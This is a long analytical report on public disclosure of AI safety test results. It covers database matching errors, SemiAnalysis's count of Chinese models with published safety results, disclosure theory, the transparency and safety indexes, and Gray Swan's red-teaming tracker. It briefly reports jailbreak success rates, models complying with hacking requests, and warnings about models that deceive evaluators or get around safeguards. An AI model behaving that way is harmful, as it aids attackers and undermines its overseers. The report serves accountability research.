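The 0.8% figure suggests that the database lacks much of the material in system cards. Anthropic's harmlessness test and OpenAI's honeypot test are the developers' own, so nobody else reports scores on them. If the database held many such tests, developer-only results would be common in the safety category. EEE's list of source organisations includes neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, though some of their results may have come in through papers and leaderboards. For now, Evaluation Cards mostly covers public benchmarks, and readers will often not find the numbers from a particular system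 card there.

The category labels add some uncertainty. The researchers had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label each benchmark from its name alone, then checked the labels by hand. They corrected 17, including the one for JudgeBench, which Haiku had labeled as law, though it tests how well models grade other models. They reserved the safety label for tests of harm avoidance, toxicity and red teaming, then added it to four cybersecurity tests. A test of dangerous virology knowledge would probably still be labeled science.

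### Wrong names and merged versions

Names are a problem at this scale. EEE's list of its most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each, and another for "Human". Software has to combine the two Claude entries or it will miss half of that model's results, but if it matches names too loosely, it will also combine entries that should stay separate.

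The researchers tested their name-matching software by checking its matches by hand for random samples of 200 model names, 200 metric names and 200 benchmark names. It was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If the errors were independent, all three names in a result would be right only about 66% of the time. The actual share could well be higher, because common names are easier to match and appear in more results. But the researchers had developed the matching rules on the same data, so the software may do worse on new names.

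A wrong match can create a false disagreement, since different tests naturally produce different scores. Filing the same test under two names can hide a real disagreement. The 51.9% figure is based on only 181 cases, so a few dozen matching errors could change it considerably.

Merging model versions causes the same problem. The software files GPT-4o's snapshot of 20 November 2024 under "GPT-4o", with the date in a separate field, and it merges compressed copies of a model with the original. This makes it easier to find every score for GPT-4o. But two snapshots can behave differently, so a comparison by model name alone may make a change in the model look like a disagreement between testers.

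One of the paper's examples may have this flaw. It reports that Hugging Face scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact scored it at 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, and the example doesn't specify which was tested. A 41-point gap is about what one would expect between a very small model and a large one.

### Wrong scores and repeated ones

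The accuracy check covered names but not whether the scores were copied correctly. This matters because 71% of the runs in EEE come from alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, and papers print their results in many different layouts. EEE's validator checks that a score is a number in the right field, so it would accept 36 in place of 63.

The conversion programs can also produce wrong values. When the program for one popular testing tool finds no score for a question, it records a zero and marks the answer as wrong. On a knowledge test, this makes the model look slightly worse. On a test that counts successful attacks, where lower is better, a missing result would look like a failed attack.

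Anyone who finds an error can have it corrected. EEE keeps the old record and marks it as retracted or links it to a replacement, so that researchers can still repeat earlier analyses. This suits system cards, which developers often revise, though somebody still has to notice each revision.

Repeated results are harder to deal with. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 97% of harmful requests. A leaderboard copies the figure, and a research paper prints it in a table of rival models. EEE could then hold three matching records from three organisations, although only one test took place. Its validator warns about likely duplicates from the same evaluator but accepts them, so whoever analyses the data has to remove them.

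The provenance signal may make this worse. As written, its formula counts a score as having several reporters whenever it has more than one record, even if all the records came from one test. The comparability signal wouldn't help either, because copies of the same score always match.

Sharing results more widely makes this more likely. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to make an EEE score also appear on a model's Hugging Face page. The posted score links to the full record, which is the right safeguard, but a program that collects only the number will lose the link. Matching scores should therefore count as confirmation only if their records show separate runs, each with its own date and settings, but most results in the database are missing the settings.

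## A count of missing safety results: SemiAnalysis on Chinese developers

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, listed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and looked for a published safety result for each one. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. This approach can identify models with no published results, which a database built from published scores is little help in finding.

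The SemiAnalysis list covers releases up to 15 September 2026 by the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Only nine releases, or 1.1%, had a safety result at or before launch, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

### How SemiAnalysis counted

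Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method. The list has 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. For each one, SemiAnalysis recorded its release date, its licence and whether the public can download it. The researchers then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, ways round the safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general statements that a company trains its models safely or tests them, and they didn't apply a result for a family's main model to its other sizes and versions.

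Leaving out the general statements seems right, since a reader can't do anything with them. It also changes the total a lot. Chae and colleagues' looser keyword search counted 75.2% of popular Hugging Face models as having safety information. They looked at different models, but much of the gap between that figure and 3.6% probably comes from how safety information was defined.

A single toxicity score with no sample size would apparently count as much as Anthropic's 319 pages, so the figure of 31 does not mean 31 system cards. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* that only four of the nine launch documents covered the model's behaviour and only three covered cyberattack or biological capabilities. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a full assessment of dangerous capabilities. SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published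 tests for all three of these risks (cyber, biological and loss of control).

The counts of 31 and 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases unaccounted for. Reuters doesn't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis found something about safety for these releases that fell short of its definition, such as a general claim of testing or a result for a related model. Even if all 13 counted, the share would rise only to 5.1%.

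Antipov reports that 16 releases got their results after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Those and the nine releases with results at launch account for only 25 of the 31. Perhaps SemiAnalysis couldn't date the other six results.

### 857 of what?

The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. Developers of downloadable models often publish them in families. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models trained on R1's output. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, a developer that thoroughly tested only the largest of seven such models and published all the results would score one out of seven, while a rival that released one model with one refusal rate would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies' safety by these percentages because companies name versions and sizes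 differently.

The rule has some justification, because a small model trained on a larger one's output may not learn to refuse the same requests, so the larger model's result is weak evidence about the small one. But separate results for every size are a lot to expect, and a reader who sees "3.6% of models" will probably assume the 857 models are all products like ChatGPT.

The share of models with a safety result depends heavily on which models are counted. Suppose each of the nine companies had released seven major models since 2021 (an invented figure), for a total of 63. If all 31 results belonged to those models, 49% would have a result, and at most 14% would have had one at launch. These shares would be lower if some of the 31 results belong to minor models, as may well be the case. Excluding only the 116 research models makes little difference, because 31 out of the remaining 741 is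 still only 4.2%.

Old models also raise the total, since hardly anyone expected developers to publish such results in 2021, two years before OpenAI's GPT-4 card. But age can't be the main explanation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common only in the last two years, and Antipov reports that 93% of those on the list have no published results. That is only slightly below the 94.9% for the whole list.

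The number of safety results published at launch is more reliable than any of the percentages because it doesn't depend on the denominator. Nine companies together published nine safety results at launch in more than five years, while Anthropic alone published at least four system cards between June and early September 2026.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. A fair figure would have to include flagship models, small and experimental models from Google and Meta, releases such as GPT-4.1 that had no card, and releases whose reports came late. The American share would presumably be higher than 3.6% but far lower than the long cards for the flagship models suggest.

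Antipov's headline claims that China threw out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, although his article says that developers may have tested in private. The count supports neither claim in the headline, because it includes no figure for Silicon Valley and the developers had few rules about publication to begin with. None of the nine signed the White House commitments of 2023, and only Z.ai and MiniMax signed the looser Seoul commitments. China Economic Review's headline, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), keeps to what SemiAnalysis measured.

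### Results that exist elsewhere

The Reuters text in The Indian Express includes no reply from any of the nine developers. The closest is an older general document in which DeepSeek says that it runs safety evaluations, attacks its own models to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. Arab 48 points out that SemiAnalysis excluded this kind of statement. DeepSeek's statement may be true, but outsiders can't check it against any particular model. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a LessWrong post that argues for Chinese rules on such testing, is more critical and states that DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before it released the weights of its model V3.2. Outsiders can observe only that the documentation is missing, not whether DeepSeek tested the model.

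Chinese developers certainly hold some test results, because the state requires them. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, to get a product onto the Cyberspace Administration of China's register, a company must submit a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 risk categories. The model must also answer a long series of sensitive questions properly. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal figure of 20,000 to 70,000 questions in the test database. The register has more than 6,000 filings, including 67 from Alibaba and three from DeepSeek.

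Much of this testing concerns political sensitivity, violence and discrimination, so the filings may contain little about biological weapons or an agent that escapes its sandbox. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, warns of models that deceive evaluators or get around their safeguards, but according to SemiAnalysis it imposes no duties that depend on how capable a model is. So a company that publishes no result on toxic answers probably kept the result to itself or gave it to the regulator, but if it publishes none on biology, it may well be that nobody ran the test.

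Sometimes a developer isn't entirely free to publish. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. Z.ai later took the list off its website and announced that future findings would be released through state databases. Chinese companies must also report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but don't have to disclose them to the public. Colville notes that the same is true in the United States.

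Outside groups have run some of the missing tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recorded that Z.ai had reported no results on cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.2, then ran such tests itself. It found the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI. Just Security reports that in an earlier CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

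CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, so it helps that Chinese testers have also published unflattering results. A state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* explains that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, invites companies to register their models for safety tests, then issues certificates and publishes results. An earlier ChinAI issue, *Abandoned?*, expressed disappointment with the follow-up to three Chinese safety benchmarks, including CAICT's. CAICT has continued its work since then, with results for AI agents in the second quarter of 2026.

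SemiAnalysis searched the developers' own documents, so these outside tests don't affect its count. That is reasonable for measuring what developers disclose, but someone deciding whether to use GLM-5.2 should also consider the outside tests.

### Why silence ought to look bad

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that companies with something good to report will end up forcing everyone else to report too. They assumed that a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost, that it may stay silent but can't lie, and that buyers know all this.

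Suppose every AI developer has a safety result between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest and all values are equally likely. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume that each result is average, at 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once they do, the remaining developers all lie between 0 and 0.5, so readers assume 0.25 for them. Now those above 0.25 want to publish, which lowers the assumption to 0.125, and so on.

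This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at a threshold *t* where a developer scoring *t* gains nothing by publishing. If everyone below *t* is silent, the silent developers' average score is *t*/2, so *t* must equal *t*/2, which is true only when *t* = 0. Everyone then publishes except the very worst developer, who gains nothing either way.

If the argument held for the Chinese releases, all 813 that came without published safety results would be as unsafe as a model can be. Nobody believes that, so at least one of the argument's assumptions must be wrong.

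### Dye's reply

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) offers a possible explanation for why companies stay silent. Readers often don't know whether a silent company has a result to publish. If some companies have none, a company with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them, so readers can't fairly assume that silence means a bad result.

Take the same example, but suppose that only half the developers have a result, and that having one is unrelated to how safe the model is. Readers know the proportion but not which developers are which. The silent developers then fall into two groups:

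- Half of all developers have no result. Their models average 0.5.
- A share of *t*/2 have a result below the threshold *t* and are hiding it. Their models average *t*/2.

A developer exactly at the threshold doesn't care whether it publishes, so *t* must equal the average over both groups:

t = (½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2)

Multiplying out gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers with a result below 0.41 stay silent, and those with a higher result publish it. About 71% of all developers are then silent, and about 29% of those are hiding a bad result. A reader should lower their estimate for a silent developer from 0.5 to 0.41, a fairly mild penalty.

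The penalty grows as more developers have results. If *q* is the share of developers without results, the threshold is √q / (1 + √q), which gives the following values.

| Share of developers with a result | Those below this stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

So a developer's silence is bad news if readers are fairly sure it tested its model, but means very little if hardly any developers test.

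Working backwards, a publication rate of 3.6% would imply in this model that only about 7% of releases had a result, and that developers were hiding about half of those. Given how much testing the Chinese register requires, 7% looks too low for the main products. It is more plausible for the whole list, because developers may never have tested many of the variants separately. Still, Dye's reply alone probably doesn't explain why so few results were published.

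### How well this fits AI developers

Dye's central assumption fits well, since outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer ran a given test, but the rest of the argument fits less well.

The biggest problem is readers who don't penalise developers for withholding results. In the version where every developer has a result, suppose readers keep treating a model with no published result as average, however many rivals publish. The threshold then stays at 0.5 instead of falling to 0, and half of the developers lose nothing by withholding their results. If readers ignore safety altogether and choose a model for its price and coding scores, even a developer with an excellent result has no reason to publish it, so nobody can infer anything about a model's safety from a missing result.

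Something similar may be true of people who download models, since the most popular models in Chae and colleagues' survey had no fuller safety documentation than the rest. People don't seem suspicious enough of silence in simpler settings either. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, published by Jin, Luca and Martin in 2021, describes laboratory experiments in which people tended to guess too high when their partners chose not to reveal a number, even though the partners who stayed silent mostly had low numbers.

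The theory also assumes that developers can publish results without effort or risk, and that they do so truthfully. A short table of refusal rates takes little work, but a biological test with expert baselines takes a lot of work to write up, and some details could help an attacker. A developer with a merely decent result may reasonably decide not to publish it. Outright lying is risky, but a developer can choose a test or set-up that makes its model look good, so a published figure isn't the reliable proof of quality that Grossman and Milgrom had in mind.

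Readers also don't all agree on what a good result is. A high score for finding software flaws worries a regulator but attracts a security company. Z.ai's public list of vulnerabilities could have served as both an advertisement and a warning, so it can't be placed on a single scale from 0 to 1.

One result that DeepSeek published is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers reveal only what flatters them. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure from DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate risk control system dealt with the problem, so perhaps it didn't regard the figure as damaging. But Lingua Sinica still obtained instructions for making drugs and weapons through DeepSeek's website, where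 that system was presumably running. Publishing the figure made DeepSeek easier to criticise than companies that published nothing.

Requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities would make silence more informative, even if they could keep the results private. In Dye's model, readers would rate a silent developer at 0.41 if they knew that half of developers had a result, and at 0.09 if they knew that 99% did. This would put pressure on developers only if the people choosing between models noticed the silence and cared about it.

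## Scores built on disclosures: the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index

Some groups turn companies' disclosures into points or grades, because a low score is easier to notice than an empty cell in a table. The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for disclosure itself. The AI Safety Index grades how responsibly companies handle safety, but it relies largely on what they disclose.

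### A hundred points for openness

Foundation models are large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored ten developers of such models to get them to share more information. Researchers mainly from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have since published two more editions. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

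Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a sufficient answer. Some rules are strict. A company gets the point for reproducible risk tests, for example, only if it publishes the code and prompts. Other rules award a point even when the public doesn't get the information. A company that can't give its energy use because its cloud provider has the figures still gets the point if it admits this and names the provider.

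The researchers contacted 23 companies about the 2025 edition, and seven sent reports on their flagship models. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company then had a week to make its first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and final scores were 9.71 points higher than initial ones. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Letting companies respond catches mistakes, but it also rewards them for putting effort into dealing with the researchers, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

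For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched for information themselves and also had an AI agent search. On average, the agent found more than the researchers did on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. The researchers checked its findings by hand and combined the two searches. If a team of specialists can overlook that much published material, a blank in a less careful ledger is weak evidence that a company published nothing.

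### Why the 2025 scores can't be compared with earlier ones

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Indicators | Source of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Companies (7), researchers (6) |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Most of the best-known developers scored between 26 and 46. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM's tests were reproducible.

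The lower average doesn't establish Wan and colleagues' conclusion that the earlier progress has reversed, because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. The researchers deliberately made several indicators harder, and only nine stayed the same. Four companies were new, and all four scored below the average, according to the website of the Stanford centre behind the project (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

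Comparing each company with itself avoids only the second problem. Meta lost 29 points between 2024 and 2025 and Mistral lost 37, but the totals don't show how much of that came from the new indicators. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024, while the researchers wrote the 2025 one. Individual disclosures are better evidence of change. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

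The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the indicators were the same in both years. But the method changed in 2024, when companies could publish new information in the reports they wrote for the index.

### From evidence to a letter grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

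- *Risk Assessment* (6 indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for finding flaws.
- *Current Harms* (9) covers results on outside safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- *Safety Frameworks* (4) covers how the company's policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risk.
- *Existential Safety* (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
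- *Governance and Accountability* (4) covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- *Information Sharing* (10) covers openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford.

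Each expert gave every company a letter grade in each domain they assessed, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The letters convert to numbers on the American grade scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the number by about 0.3. If three experts gave a company B, C+ and C in one domain, its score there would be (3.0 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or 2.43, which is a C+. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

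| Company | Overall | Winter 2025 | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
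| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI has a C in the published table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C appears to be correct, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the other overall grades fit a rule of rounding down. Even if all seven experts had graded every domain, about three of them grading OpenAI one step higher in one domain would have kept its grade from falling.

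OpenAI's fall from C+ is therefore weak evidence that its safety practices got worse. The institute had also added the indicators on incidents and military use since the winter edition, and the panel had a new member.

### Tracing DeepSeek's F

The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence sheets that the experts received, so readers can check the evidence for a grade. DeepSeek's Risk Assessment sheet, which covers its model V4, is almost empty. Tests in all five risk areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation) are marked "Not Mentioned", as are elicitation, trials with human participants, and independent review of the tests. The institute's staff found no public mention of outside testing before release and no reward programme for finding flaws. DeepSeek didn't answer the survey.

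The experts' grading scale defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." The sheet shows only that DeepSeek published no assessment, which is weak support for the first half of that definition, and it contains no evidence that serious harm is uncontrolled. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

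Publishing even a few test results can help a developer's grade in this domain. xAI got a D- for a sheet that lists scores on several standard biology and cybersecurity tests, with no assigned risk level and no outside testing. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release and got an F, the same grade as DeepSeek, which had told the institute nothing.

DeepSeek does better on the transparency index, with 32 points to xAI's 14. Wan and colleagues gave it 44% of the points for computing power and gave Anthropic and OpenAI none. DeepSeek had been fairly open about how it built its earlier model R1, which is useful to researchers but gives little indication of whether the model is dangerous.

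The two indexes differ most clearly on whistleblowing. Wan and colleagues award a point if a company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers. The institute's experts also consider how good the policy is and how the company treats its staff. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

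### Better scores for the same model

AI21 Labs gained its 19 points during the response phase, after it had released the model. A transparency index should work this way, but a reader who mistakes the total for a safety score will think the model improved.

A company can also improve its AI Safety Index grade without changing its model. Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. In Safety Frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got credit for signing general commitments, although neither had published a framework. Current Harms is partly an exception because it uses results from outside benchmarks, which can change when the model does.

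These improvements can still make a company safer. A good whistleblower policy may expose a dangerous decision, and a safety framework may stop a later release. But a reader can't tell from the total score which changes matter.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, graded twelve companies on their written safety frameworks alone. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

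So a company could score three times the median by copying the best passages from its competitors. Stelling and colleagues consider the 54% evidence that companies could do better now, which seems fair, since at least one company has already made each commitment. But they also say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not its quality, and that companies might not keep their commitments.

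Anthropic's 34% also sounds much worse than the B- the institute's experts gave it for Safety Frameworks, although the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that domain. Anthropic had revised its policy in the meantime, and the experts criticised the revision for weakening its promise to pause. Most of the contrast probably comes from the scales, since SaferAI compared the frameworks with what it would expect of a nuclear plant operator, while the experts used a less demanding standard. Because the two assessments share criteria and evidence, they don't independently confirm that Anthropic's framework is the best.

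### Do the weights matter?

The transparency index gives each disclosure one point, which is itself a choice about weights. A company gets the same credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for publishing the results of its risk tests. It can earn 12 points for disclosures about how it acquired its data, but only five in the category for risks. This is defensible for an index of general openness, but the separate category scores are more useful to a reader interested in safety.

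The AI Safety Index weights its domains equally, although they contain different numbers of indicators. If an expert also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each indicator in Safety Frameworks would make up 1/24 of the overall grade, and each one in Information Sharing 1/60. The institute argues that experts should be free to emphasise what they consider most important, but accepts that this makes the grades less consistent.

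Stelling and colleagues set numerical weights in advance. The four parts of their assessment appear to count equally, since the best available scores for the parts (75%, 54%, 47% and 39%) average to the overall 54%. They published a score, quotations and reasons for all 780 combinations of company and criterion so that outsiders could check their judgements. This is more useful than the institute's approach of keeping individual experts' grades confidential.

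The objection that the weights are arbitrary is stronger for some companies than for others. In every domain of the AI Safety Index, Anthropic's grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is higher than Meta's, so almost any weighting would leave those four in the same order. The order of the lower-ranked companies is more sensitive to the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both score higher than Meta on Current Harms, while xAI scores higher than both of them on Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks.

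### AI Lab Watch and the cost of keeping up

AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, rates AI companies on safety in a table of percentages, with explanations for each cell. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced a rebuilt version of the site, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value.

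One of the site's designers added that the numbers help visitors find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. That is a good reason to have them. Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and called it silly to base percentages on guesswork. The designer's defence doesn't resolve this objection, because numbers can help visitors find things without measuring anything precisely.

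Such work also goes out of date quickly. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that the site was last updated on 15 September 2025. The institute used the site's list of companies' safety research but had to add newer research itself.

Larger projects also fall behind new releases. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year. Companies chose their flagship models as of May, and the results came out in December. Evidence collection for the AI Safety Index ended six days before Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, so Anthropic's risk grade in July was based on the older Claude Opus 4.7.

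### The scorer's agenda

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to take extreme risks more seriously, and its choice of indicators for the AI Safety Index reflects this. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the superintelligence statement, which measures agreement with a policy position. One of the index's six domains is strategy for existential risk. The institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this, but it includes the domain because prominent researchers consider such planning urgent.

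The institute's main safeguard is that outside experts decide the grades. It chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The safeguard is only partial, because the institute's staff chose the indicators and prepared the evidence. Some of the experts also hold strong public views. David Krueger initiated a well-known statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

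Without the Existential Safety domain, Anthropic would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI from C to C+. Google DeepMind and Meta would keep their grades, and the order of the four wouldn't change. By this partial test, the institute's concern with extreme risk makes the industry look worse but doesn't explain why Anthropic comes first.

The transparency index has a possible conflict of interest because Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and write that they had finalised all the scores before he started, that he had no further role, and that another author reviewed his contributions.

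### Do companies pay for candour?

When a company reports bad news, critics can quote it against the company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index largely avoids this problem because it gives a company the same point whether the risk results it discloses are good or bad.

The AI Safety Index can also treat a developer that discloses a weakness more harshly than one that doesn't. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute criticised this and recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier. Anthropic's sheet has no information on the timing, and Anthropic received no such recommendation. The institute also writes that only OpenAI had disclosed this timing, but its own sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use, for which Meta deserved credit.

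OpenAI seems to have lost little, since it still led the Risk Assessment domain. The experts also praised Alibaba Cloud for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave. In this index, publishing nothing usually hurts a company's score more than disclosing problems does, but a company that already publishes a lot may still gain by leaving out one embarrassing detail.

### Did the scores change what companies publish?

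The best evidence that the indexes led companies to disclose more comes from 2024, when 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted wrote reports for the transparency index. Wan and colleagues write that companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This information earned AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha about half of their points. The companies released it in reports written for the index, so the index almost certainly prompted them to publish it then. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) claims more cautiously that the index drives improvement together with other interventions.

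Later editions offer smaller examples. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed how they protect their models from theft, some for the first time because of the index. The Future of Life Institute published details about whistleblower protection that Meta and Google DeepMind gave in its survey. These disclosures are useful, but they mostly concern company policy and don't show that scores have led companies to run more safety tests or publish less favorable results.

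Companies have also become less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of the companies it contacted for the transparency index in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined said it wasn't really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. In 2026, xAI skipped the AI Safety Index survey for the first time since the first edition.

The five big American developers in the 2025 transparency index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. Refusing to take part can be an even easier way to avoid a low rank. Microsoft and Nvidia declined. The researchers scored xAI from public documents but didn't do the same for these two companies, so neither has a score.

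## Independent measurement as a comparison: Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

Nvidia could decline to take part in the transparency index, but it can't opt out of outside tests, because anyone can download and run its open-weight models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, on 1 December 2026. The company writes the benchmarks, tests new releases on them and publishes the results.

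In early December the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the subjects of those 12 as cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, human-AI interaction and bias. These match the areas Gray Swan calls general risks, so Nvidia probably did not help develop the benchmarks on what Gray Swan calls catastrophic risks, such as chemical weapons, biological weapons and loss of control.

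### The same test for every model

Within each benchmark, Gray Swan gives every model the same tasks and applies the same definition of failure. This removes many of the mismatches that spoil comparisons between system cards, such as OpenAI and Anthropic each using their own variant of OSWorld 2.0. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests or checking the items for errors.

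Many of the attacks come from the Arena, a series of public competitions in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once, and 2.8% of all attempts worked. Attacks that worked on earlier models may understate how vulnerable a new model is, because a real attacker would adapt to the new model.

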